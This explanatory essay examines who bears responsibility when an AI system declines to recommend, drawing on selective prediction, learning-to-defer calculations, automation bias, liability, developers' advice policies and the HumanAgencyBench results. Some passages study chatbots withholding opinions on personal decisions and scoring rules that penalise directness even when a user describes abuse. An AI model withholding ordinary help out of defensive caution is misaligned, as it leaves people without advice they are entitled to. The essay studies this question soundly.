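# Responsibility and accountability when an AI declines to recommend

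## What it means for an AI to decline to recommend

Many people now use software to help them make weighty decisions. A bank's system predicts whether a borrower will default, and a chatbot answers a question about a marriage. Some of these systems also recommend, which means naming an action to take, such as rejecting the loan or seeing a counsellor. Others take part in the decision without recommending an action, which is called withholding. A system may withhold because its output is too uncertain in that case, because its designers built it to show only evidence, or because a rule reserves the choice for a person. The decision-maker is whoever makes the final choice.

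In one hospital example, a patient arrives badly short of breath, with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The patient may have any combination of the three, or none, so the doctor must decide on each separately. A model uses the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details to score each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for a positive diagnosis. Suppose it scores heart failure at 80 and COPD at 15, but the screen shows the message "the model defers to you" in place of a score for pneumonia.

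Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) built this set-up for an experiment with 259 clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Clinicians who would see the message had to tick a box beforehand confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Officially, then, the AI's silence is not evidence for or against the condition. The high score for heart failure does not rule the condition out either, since a patient can have both, so the doctor still has to decide about the antibiotics.

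### Four kinds of withholding

The missing pneumonia score is an abstention because the system withholds its output on this case but would answer on another, usually because a built-in check rates the output as unreliable. Machine-learning researchers call this technique selective prediction. The missing score is also a deferral, because the message refers the question to a particular person. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the technical policy that determines when a system abstains from the regime users encounter, which consists of what they hear about the policy and their experience of a system that advises only on some occasions. Users of two systems with the same policy can form quite different ideas of what an abstention means. In the paper's experiment, the screen showed only "No advice available."

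Evidence-only support is designed never to recommend an option. It shows only the reasons for and against each one. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in which British hospital clinicians worked under different models of decision support. One of these, a "No Recommendation Model", might show a pregnant patient's risk of uterine rupture, but it did not recommend a caesarean section. The clinicians generally preferred this model. Several disliked getting a black-and-white answer when the decision depended partly on things the tool had not taken into account, such as a patient's trauma from an earlier delivery.

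A system may also refuse to advise because a rule puts the choice outside its job, even if its answer would have been good. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) describes a language model that refuses queries bordering on legal advice and offers general legal information instead.

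Finally, an AI can withhold a recommendation from one person and give it to another. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text without giving them "individualized medical advice", defined as a diagnosis or a suggestion for managing the illness that fits the particular patient. A separate program checks each reply for such advice and can remove it. Once the system has enough information, it ends the conversation and writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician, who remains accountable for the decision, reads and edits both, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

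Actual systems mix these kinds. g-AMIE hides its advice from the patient and also follows a regulatory rule that reserves individual diagnosis for licensed professionals. Bhatt and Sargeant cover most of these kinds with one term, "algorithmic resignation", which applies whenever an organisation deliberately limits the help its AI gives. Their reasons for limiting it include the system's weakness on unfamiliar cases, outside regulation and the user's expertise. For example, a hospital might show a prediction to a junior doctor and keep it from a senior one.

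### Albright's range of decision settings

How much a decision-maker loses when a recommendation is removed depends on what information the algorithm still provides. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright (2025) ranks decision settings from least to most reliant on an algorithm. People get no algorithmic information in the first setting, predictions alone in the second, and predictions with recommendations in the third. In the fourth, rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

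Albright defines a recommendation as "a normative mapping from predictions to actions". Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and the same predictions are compatible with many answers. A tool may rate a defendant as a moderate risk, but whether that should mean release without money bail is a policy question. Kentucky's legislature answered it, and Albright found that judges became more lenient once a recommendation accompanied the risk levels that most judges were already using.

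Evidence-only support gives the user predictions alone, or slightly less when a tool only highlights parts of the patient's record. The chatbot that lists pros and cons provides a similar level of support. When a tool that normally recommends abstains, its user drops one setting, to predictions alone, if the prediction stays on the screen, and two settings, to no algorithmic advice, if it doesn't. g-AMIE has to be classified separately for the patient and the physician, because during the interview the patient has no algorithmic advice, while the physician will soon have both a prediction and a recommendation.

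The doctor with the breathless patient sees predictions for heart failure and COPD but no recommended treatment, although a score of 80 nearly amounts to a recommendation when each diagnosis has a single standard treatment. For pneumonia, the doctor sees no prediction but knows that the model assessed the patient and withheld one. A doctor in a hospital without the software would not have even that information. Developers mostly evaluate selective prediction in simulations that treat these two doctors as identical. Jabbour and colleagues ran their experiment to test that assumption.

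### Automation bias

The main reason for an AI to withhold a recommendation is automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this bias leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag, based on evidence from settings such as aviation. The report also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

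Automation bias is likely on a hospital ward. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) says the danger is greatest when the operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Better software may increase the danger. Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that participants in such studies made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Presumably people check a system less once they trust it, so they are more likely to miss its rare failures.

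Withholding a wrong pneumonia score prevents a doctor from following it. It is much less certain to prevent a doctor from overlooking a problem because the software did not raise it, which happens when the doctor takes the blank to mean that pneumonia is unlikely. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians left more patients undertreated after a deferral than they did with no AI.

### Responsibility and accountability

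Suppose the doctor gives diuretics for the heart and no antibiotics, and the patient turns out to have had pneumonia too. This is a false negative, a failure to treat a case that needed it. The question of who is responsible then has several meanings, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about civilian harm and military AI, gives a plain question for each meaning, and the table adapts these questions to the patient's case.

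| Sense | Plain question | The untreated pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made this happen? | The lack of antibiotics, and perhaps the lack of a score |
| Role | Whose duty was it to act? | The doctor's, to treat the patient; the hospital's, to choose its software with care |
| Legal | Who is liable? | Whoever breached a legal duty to the patient and so caused the harm |
| Moral | Who must answer for it? | Anyone who helped cause it, could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result |

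Porter and colleagues count something as causally responsible for an outcome if it was a necessary part of any set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. This is a low bar, and an AI's failure to produce an output, which they class as an omission, can meet it. In their view, the AI cannot be legally or morally responsible because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently, so legal and moral responsibility has to be sought among people and institutions.

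Liability and moral responsibility both require that a person caused a harm, but causing it is never enough. Liability usually means a duty to pay compensation. In common-law countries it most often arises through negligence, which requires that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Moral responsibility requires control and knowledge, and blame also requires that the person fell below some standard of care for others. Porter and colleagues also ask whether the person's role was reasonable, meaning clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with their other duties. Expecting a driver to take over a self-driving car instantly is unreasonable by this standard. It may also be unreasonable for a hospital to expect a doctor to diagnose pneumonia unaided in a few minutes, between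 other patients.

Accountability is narrower than any of this. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". Bovens had in mind European Union officials, whose forums are parliaments, courts and audit offices. A doctor's forum might be a hospital review, a professional regulator or a court.

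Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences need not be formal punishments, since many ombudsmen get redress for people without the power to punish. Transparency alone is also not enough. A hospital log of every deferral would help a forum, but it would not oblige anyone to answer the forum's questions.

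The doctor is clearly an actor in this sense, because a review panel can ask why the patient received no antibiotics. The doctor could defend the diuretics by citing the score of 80, but has nothing to cite for pneumonia. This kind of protection from blame is called cover, and it is strongest when a decision-maker has followed an explicit recommendation. The people who chose the confidence level below which the software makes no recommendation also made a decision that affected the patient, but it is much less clear whether they answer to a forum.

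### Two rival claims

Supporters of withholding claim that it returns the decision to the person. Bhatt and Sargeant write of a "veil of selectivity" that empowers people to decide without help from potentially misleading systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this claim some support by describing automation bias as a threat to agency, a person's ability to reach and act on a choice that reflects their own reasons and values. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, favour tools that predict the effect of each treatment without recommending one. They argue that clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions in which they have "genuine understanding and agency".

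The opposing claim is that withholding a recommendation moves work and blame to the person. Somebody still has to decide about the pneumonia, and the AI's makers no longer have an answer of their own on record. Lawton and colleagues call a clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink in engineering, when the clinician absorbs liability for a whole system because they are the easiest party to sue. They concede that dropping the recommendation may not change this. In June 2026, Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, was still warning of responsibility for defective AI "defaulting to clinicians". Bhatt and Sargeant describe a 2023 verdict in which jurors cleared Tesla's driver-assistance system over a fatal crash because drivers had notice that they must keep full control. That case did not involve a withheld recommendation, but "the model defers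 to you" could serve as the same sort of notice. As for the work, Wolczynski and colleagues point out that an unsure user has to interpret the system's silence as well as make the original decision.

Both claims can be true of the same case. A doctor may gain real control over the pneumonia decision along with all the blame for it, and many people would think that fair. The harder cases are those where someone takes the blame without having the time, information or skill to decide well.

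To support the first claim, a study would need to show that when an AI declines to recommend, people decide at least as well as they would with no AI involved, and that their errors do not lean in one direction. Their choices should also follow their own reasons, so that two patients with identical scores but different wishes can end up with different treatments. Slower decisions, greater distress or higher ratings of difficulty after the AI declines would support the second claim. Evidence about blame would need to show that courts, regulators or ordinary observers hold the decision-maker more responsible, and the developer less, when the AI gives no recommendation. For either claim, a workflow with no AI is a stricter comparison than a wrong recommendation, because declining nearly always looks better than being wrong.

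The limited evidence does not clearly support either claim. The clinicians in the 2025 study by Lawton and colleagues generally preferred the tool without recommendations, which favours the first claim, although a preference is weak evidence of good decisions. They also widely said that they would be liable if a patient came to harm. In a study of 455 people making personal finance decisions, Wolczynski and colleagues found that abstention appeared to reduce the cognitive burden (the time, effort and distress involved in a decision) for participants who rated their own expertise highly. Those participants also accepted later advice more often, while the others tended to accept it less. But participants rated the burden at the end, and the main test of acceptance used questions where everyone received advice, so the results don't show how well people decided when the advice was missing.

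## How an AI comes to withhold a recommendation

An AI can withhold a recommendation because of a calculation about the particular case, as with the missing pneumonia score. This calculation depends on error rates that someone can measure, at least in principle. An AI can also withhold a recommendation because its developer has written a rule for a whole class of questions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, based on a view about what people ought to decide for themselves.

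### Chow's rejection rule

The calculation of when to withhold an answer is older than modern AI. In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C.K. Chow worked it out for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could name a blurred letter, or reject it and leave it for other handling.

The machine should answer a case when p, the probability that its answer is wrong, is below D ÷ E, where D is the loss from passing the case on and E is the loss from an error. Otherwise it should pass the case on. This is because the average loss is p × E from answering and D from passing the case on. If an error is ten times as bad as passing the case on, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is under 10%. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors while passing on the same share of cases.

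The proof assumes that the machine has the true value of p. A real classifier only estimates it, and the estimate can be badly off, especially on cases unlike those in its training data. Suppose the cutoff is 20%, and the model estimates its chance of error at 10% on a type of X-ray that it actually misreads 30% of the time. It will answer all of those cases when it should decline them.

### Selective prediction

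Selective prediction usually applies Chow's idea to an existing model by setting a confidence threshold. Researchers judge the result by its coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and its accuracy on those cases. Lower coverage usually brings higher accuracy, because the model drops the cases it is least sure of.

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients for pneumonia and gets 150 wrong, an accuracy of 85%. The hospital then sets a threshold that withholds the 200 least certain outputs, of which 90 would have been wrong. The model now answers 800 cases with 60 errors, so its accuracy is 92.5% at 80% coverage.

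Neither figure behind this apparently large improvement covers the 200 patients who still need a decision. If the doctors get 30 of those patients wrong, the hospital makes 90 errors in all, and if they get 50 wrong, it makes 110. Both totals are lower than the model's original 150, but the reported accuracy is 92.5% either way. The threshold also discarded 110 correct outputs, some of which might have helped the doctors.

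### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method they called learning to defer. Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty to every rejected case. Learning to defer instead penalises the system during training for the model's mistakes when it answers, and for the mistakes of the person it defers to, such as a doctor, when it doesn't.

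Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, h the probability that the person gets the deferred case wrong, E the cost of an error, and T the cost of the person's time. Answering has an expected cost of p × E, and deferring has an expected cost of h × E + T, so the AI should answer when p is below h + T ÷ E.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 10, a person errs in 15% of deferred cases, and the person's time counts as a loss of 0.5 per case. Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 + 0.5 = 2, so the AI should answer whenever its own chance of error is below 20%. Between 15% and 20%, the AI should answer even though it is more likely than the person to be wrong, because the extra accuracy from deferring isn't worth the person's time.

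The person's error rate can also differ by type of case. If a radiologist misses a condition only 3% of the time, the expected loss from deferring is 0.8 and the cutoff drops to 8%. If the same radiologist gets another condition wrong 40% of the time, the expected loss is 4.5 and the AI should answer even at a 44% chance of error. A well-designed system may therefore defer a case where its chance of error is fairly low and answer one where it is very high, so a doctor who takes every deferral as a sign of a hard case will sometimes be mistaken.

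The weak point is the figure for h, the person's error rate. Developers usually estimate it from records of people working without the AI, but a deferral can change how people work, as it did for the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Suppose that deferral raises the person's error rate from 15% to 25%. The expected loss from deferring is now 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 = 3, so the cutoff should be 30%. A system that keeps the old cutoff of 20% will defer a case on which its chance of error is 22%, with an expected loss of 3, when answering would have had an expected loss of 2.2. The right rule for deferring therefore depends on how people behave after a deferral, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

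Instead of having the AI answer more often, the hospital could give doctors extra time on each deferred case. If this added 0.5 to the cost of deferral but brought the error rate back down to 15%, the total would be 2.5 instead of 3. A doctor who receives forty deferrals in a shift will probably do worse on each than a doctor who receives five, in which case h and the cutoff depend on each other.

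A developer who checks only the doctor's overall accuracy can also miss a change in the kind of error. Suppose a false negative carries a loss of 16 and a false positive a loss of 4, and the doctor's 15% of errors are split equally between them. The average loss from errors is 1.5, as before. If deferral leaves the error rate at 15% but makes two thirds of the errors false negatives, that average rises to 1.8 and the average loss from deferral is 2.3.

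Finally, somebody has to choose the costs. If a short-staffed hospital values its doctors' time at 1.5 instead of 0.5, deferral costs 3 and the cutoff rises to 30%, as it did when deferral made doctors less accurate. Patients might accept one of these reasons for more automation and object to the other, but they could not tell from the software's behaviour which one applied.

### Developers' rules on personal advice

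This calculation doesn't work for a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" Nobody can label the correct answer, so neither the model nor the user has an error rate. Developers rely on written guidance instead.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI ruled out a direct answer to that question and described the chatbot's role in personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding". The company had recently rolled back an update that made the model too agreeable, and was adding reminders to take breaks and working on ways to detect emotional distress. The policy was thus part of an effort to stop people from relying too heavily on the product. OpenAI offered no evidence in the post that people make better choices when the chatbot withholds its opinion.

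That post concerned one product. OpenAI's general guidance is in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Earlier versions gave two different reasons for leaving decisions to users. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also listed giving users the information they need for an informed decision as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. This second reason is close to Chow's, since it treats the user as a check on an unreliable machine. It gets weaker as the machine improves, while the first reason would apply even to a model that never made mistakes.

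The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The document's foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent, and the two can conflict when a user wants to be told what to do.

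In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be substituting its judgment for the person's. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it can raise those considerations. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

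This is looser than the August 2025 policy, because a model could follow it and still give an opinion. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked, though whether this covers a question about a boyfriend is open to interpretation. The guidance on agency is also a default. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that users and developers can change defaults but not the hard rules, which mostly forbid seriously harmful or illegal behaviour. Hints from the context can override some defaults, while others need an explicit instruction, which a user arguably gives by writing "just tell me what you would do".

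Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example could draw the same complaint, because most people would agree that a warning is harmless there. It gives the model little help with a user who has thought about a separation for a year and wants a straight answer.

Anthropic gives more weight to the harm of holding back. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions Claude would not make. It also asks for frank advice that fits the person's situation and isn't driven by defensive caution, and it treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as doing harm. If Claude declines, it should say so and not pass off a weakened answer as its best.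 Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to protect people's ability to reason their way to a conclusion. On this approach, an adviser can respect someone's autonomy by giving an honest opinion and then accepting whatever they decide. Most people would describe a good friend this way, but Claude, unlike a friend, can give the same opinion to millions of people.

### How closely models follow the rules

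These documents describe intended behaviour. In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI said it usually writes the Spec for up to three months ahead, and that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Training may lag behind a new version or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and no training process covers every situation. A model can also learn the right behaviour for the wrong reasons and then depart from it in an unfamiliar case. Constantin reports a similar admission about the October revision.

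*SpecEval* (2025) reports an older, outside audit of 16 models from six developers against written behavioural guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance but scored lower on some key guidelines, including the one on regulated advice, which normally requires a licensed professional. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 84%, against an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. Both companies have since rewritten their guidance, and newer models may do better or worse.

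### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether chatbots withhold recommendations on personal decisions. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future wilfully by taking action, and scores chatbots on six behaviours that it treats as supporting agency. One of these, "Defer Important Decisions", means leaving the choice to the user. The paper's argument concerns what philosophers call sourcehood, the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. Someone who lets a chatbot decide, after a single exchange, whether they quit a job is less fully the source of the resignation.

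OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidate queries, and the researchers' pipeline selected 500 for each behaviour. In one query, a woman with early breast cancer has four days to choose between a lumpectomy and a mastectomy. She gives the survival and recurrence rates, the costs, her fears about her body and her marriage, and the needs of her mother, who has dementia. She is exhausted, her oncologist and her therapist disagree, and she asks the AI to choose, promising to tell her surgical team whatever it picks. Chatbots consistently left such decisions to the user in early trials, so the researchers added arguments for why the AI should decide.

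Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply by starting at ten and deducting points for faults. The results below are percentages, and a higher score means the tested model left the decision more fully to the user.

| Developer | Average | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version (74.2) | Claude 3 Haiku (32.8) |
| Google | 42.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (80.5) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (17.3) |
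| Meta | 30.3 | Llama 4 Maverick (46.6) | Llama 3 70B (17.5) |
| OpenAI | 26.1 | o3 (48.8) | GPT-4.1 mini (2.1) |
| xAI | 17.8 | Grok 3 (21.4) | Grok 4 (14.2) |

The average over all 25 models was 39.2%. The typical reply expressed hesitation about making the decision but still ended with a recommendation. All 25 models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the table is not a guide to the models people use now, but it does show that a developer's written rules did little to determine a model's score. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart in April 2025, presumably under much the same guidance, and they scored 3.5% and 48.8%. GPT-5 appeared three days after the August statement and scored 37.4%, or 44.0% in its thinking mode. GPT-5's scores aren't a fair test of the promise about ChatGPT, because the researchers queried the models without the standing instructions that a finished product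 adds.

### Whether the scores measure agency

The last sentence of a reply matters when the user has promised to obey it. If the woman with breast cancer keeps that promise, the sentence determines her operation. The benchmark seems to measure withholding well, and the AI judges agreed closely on this behaviour. Agreement between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.927 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the highest of the six behaviours.

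It is much less clear that a high score means more agency for the user. One reply might tell the woman that a lumpectomy seems to suit her better, given what she has said about her body and her mother, and suggest that she ask her surgeon about recurrence first. Another might tell her kindly that only she can decide. The first reply makes far more use of her reasons, but the second could well score higher. No real person made a decision in the study, and each test was a single exchange. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of how these behaviours affect people, and they warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

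Another part of the same benchmark seems to reward the opposite behaviour. In "Avoid Value Manipulation", a user determined never to go more than five miles from their childhood home is offered a dream job 1,200 miles away with a $50,000 rise, and asks what to do. A model scores well if it accepts the unusual value and advises accordingly, so advice to turn the job down should do well. Under "Defer Important Decisions", where career changes are a standard topic, the same advice would probably lose points. Anthropic's models had the highest average of any developer for deferring and the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. A model can do well on both, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but a user with firm values and a hard choice could reasonably feel that either behaviour supported their agency.

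The researchers later tested nine newer models, released in 2026 or shortly before, under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. One prompt instructed the model to support the user's autonomy without taking control of important decisions, and another instructed it to follow requests directly and efficiently. Scores for deferring decisions differed by an average of 30 points between these two prompts, more than for any other behaviour. The gap was 51 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that some of this is just the models following instructions, because the first prompt nearly describes the behaviour being tested. Still, for most of these models, a company building a product on them can largely decide with a sentence or two whether its customers get a recommendation, and customers don't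 normally see those instructions.

A second study shows how much a model's ranking depends on the scoring rules. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) put 100 questions about break-ups, children, jobs, relocation and investments to five models. An AI judge rewarded open questions and neutral perspectives, and penalised "authoritative prescription", which means naming one course of action as the only right one. Three of the models also appear in *HumanAgencyBench*, which ranks them in the reverse order.

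| Model | Safe responses, Cahyono and Subramanian | Deferring decisions, Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.0% | 60.6% |

The comparison is rough because the top two scores in the first column are almost equal, the judge was GPT-4o itself, and the questions were short and lacked the pleading in *HumanAgencyBench*. The rules also differ, since Cahyono and Subramanian accept a modest, optional suggestion as safe. But both studies aim to protect the user's agency, and a developer choosing among these three models would draw opposite conclusions from them.

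Claude Haiku lost many of its points for being direct in clear cases, such as telling users to leave abusive partners and arguing against unsound investments. Cahyono and Subramanian call this a difference of philosophy rather than a tendency to give harmful advice, and they defend their scoring by citing non-directive counselling, in which the therapist helps clients reach their own conclusions. But a chatbot may get only one message from someone whose partner humiliates and controls them, whereas a counsellor can usually see a client again the following week.

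The same study found that the models asked more questions as the scenarios became less clear-cut, with a correlation of about 0.75. This is close to following Chow's rule, under which a model holds back more in doubtful cases and less in obvious ones. A scoring rule that penalises directness even when a user describes abuse discourages models from being direct in obvious cases.

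## What a recommendation does besides inform

The calculations behind withholding a recommendation assume that a doctor who doesn't get one loses only information about the patient. But suppose the software recommended antibiotics, the doctor gave none, and the patient turned out to have pneumonia. The doctor would have far more to explain than if the software had made no recommendation, although the patient would suffer equally in both cases. A doctor who foresees this may follow a recommendation even when it contains no new information.

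*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this idea mathematically. In the model, a recommendation changes both what people believe about a case and how severe they expect the consequences of a mistake to be for them.

### The price of a mistake

In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge deciding on bail, jailing the defendant is the safe action and release is the risky one, because a released defendant may miss court or commit a new crime. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have done neither or by releasing someone who does one or the other.

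Suppose needless jailing does 1 unit of harm and a bad release does 3, and let p be the judge's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome. The expected harm is 3p for release and 1 − p for jailing. These are equal when p is 1/4, so the judge should release anyone whose risk is at or below 25%. In general, the cutoff is the harm from needless caution divided by the sum of the harms from the two errors.

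Now suppose a tool recommends jail. A judge who releases the defendant anyway incurs a personal penalty of 2 on top of the ordinary loss, but only if the release goes badly. The judge's expected loss from release is now 5 × p, so the cutoff falls to 1/6, or about 17%.

The public's costs are still 1 and 3, so the public should still want a cutoff of 1/4. Consider a defendant whose risk the judge puts at 20% after taking the tool's advice into account. Release is better for the public because it would cost 0.6 on average, while jail would cost 0.8. But the judge feels the cost of release as 1.0, and so jails the defendant. The same happens to every defendant whose risk is between 1/6 and 1/4. A matching penalty for needlessly jailing someone against a "release" recommendation would raise the cutoff from 1/4 to 1/2.

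McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the penalty, one of which is institutional. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if every assessment of the candidate was positive. These penalties are usually lopsided. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued for it.

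The other explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, doing worse than the recommendation feels like a loss. In the example, the penalty adds 2 to an error's actual loss of 3, so the judge feels the loss as 5, or 5/3 of its actual size.

It matters which explanation is right, because a hospital can change its audits but can't do much about its doctors' psychology. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the psychological explanation some support. It reports an experiment with 290 people that compared a design that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" one, which is built around weighing evidence for possible answers. People performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations accepted less evidence as sufficient and made a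 different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The experiment was run online, so participants presumably weren't worried about being sued.

### When any recommendation is worse than none

A recommendation that people understand correctly can make their decisions worse on average only if they are penalized for departing from it, because otherwise they can disregard it. In the extreme case, the penalties are so large in both directions that people depart from the advice only when they are certain, so the tool is effectively making the decisions. If a doctor working alone is wrong in 15% of cases and the tool is wrong in 25%, giving the doctor the tool's advice will then push the error rate towards 25%.

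Better wording or a different threshold may not solve this, because every recommendation names an action and so attaches a penalty to the alternative. The result depends on there being a penalty for going against either recommendation. If only going against "jail" carried one, the designer could print "release" every time, which would convey no information but do no harm.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove only that such cases exist, and in their simplest example a recommendation helps considerably. The judge and the tool each hold a clue, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad whenever the two clues add up to 1 or more. If the two kinds of error carry losses of 1 and 3, a judge working alone has an average loss of 0.375 per case. A recommendation from the tool cuts this to 0.188 if there is no penalty, and to 0.191 if there is a penalty of 2 for a wrong decision that goes against "jail"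 advice. The penalty cancels only about 2% of the benefit. It does more damage when the tool has much less information than the judge, or when the outcome would remain uncertain even with all the available information.

The designer can reduce the damage by having the tool give the distorting recommendation less often, or by adding a third message, "don't know", which carries no penalty. With this third message, the best policy is always at least as good as the person alone or the machine alone, since the tool could send "don't know" every time or recommend its own best choice every time.

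In the example with two clues, a third message lowers the average loss from 0.191 to about 0.127. Nearly all of that improvement would happen without any penalty, because three messages convey more than two, so the example is a poor test of silence. A tool that already shows a precise risk score would be a harder test, because it would have to hide the score.

### Silence near the cutoff

A score can act as a recommendation even if the screen names no action, as the score of 80 for heart failure nearly did. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when this happens, hiding some accurate scores can improve decisions. Their example is worked here with a penalty of 2. This time both errors carry a loss of 1, so the proper cutoff is a risk of 50%. The true risk is the average of the judge's clue and the tool's clue.

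Suppose the tool's clue is 0.55. The tool doesn't have the judge's clue, so it reports a risk of 52.5%, which slightly favours jail. A judge whose own clue is 0.2 can work out that the true risk is 37.5% and should release the defendant. But the penalty lowers the judge's cutoff from 50% to 25%, so the judge jails the defendant. Every defendant with this score goes to jail, because the risk is 27.5% even when the judge's own clue is zero.

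Now suppose the tool hides its score whenever its clue is between 0.45 and 0.55. The judge assumes the tool's clue is 0.5, has no implied advice to defy, and releases anyone for whom the judge's own clue is 0.5 or less. When the tool's clue is 0.55, this is a mistake only if the judge's clue is between 0.45 and 0.5. The true risk in those cases is between 50% and 52.5%, so the choice hardly matters. The average avoidable loss falls from about 0.101 to 0.001. When the tool's clue is 0.45, hiding the score raises the avoidable loss from zero to 0.001, which is much smaller than the reduction at 0.55.

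Scores further from the cutoff contain more useful information, so hiding them is less worthwhile. With a penalty of 2, the tool should hide its score whenever its clue is between about 0.29 and 0.71, which is roughly two cases in five. With no penalty, it should never hide a score.

Deferral algorithms withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, but this tool withholds accurate scores because of how they would affect the person reading them. The designer needs to know how large the penalty is, which is hard to measure, and the judge has to read a missing score as a sign of middling risk.

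The model also assumes that people use their own information well once the pressure is gone, but many judges don't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. NBER's summary of this research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Some pressure to follow the advice would probably have helped most of these judges.

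### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Recommendations usually come with predictions, so it is hard to tell which of them changes people's decisions. Kentucky is a useful exception. Before June 2011, a court officer interviewed an arrested person, worked out a risk score from a checklist, and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The judge could hear only whether the score, which ran from 0 to 24 points, was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above).

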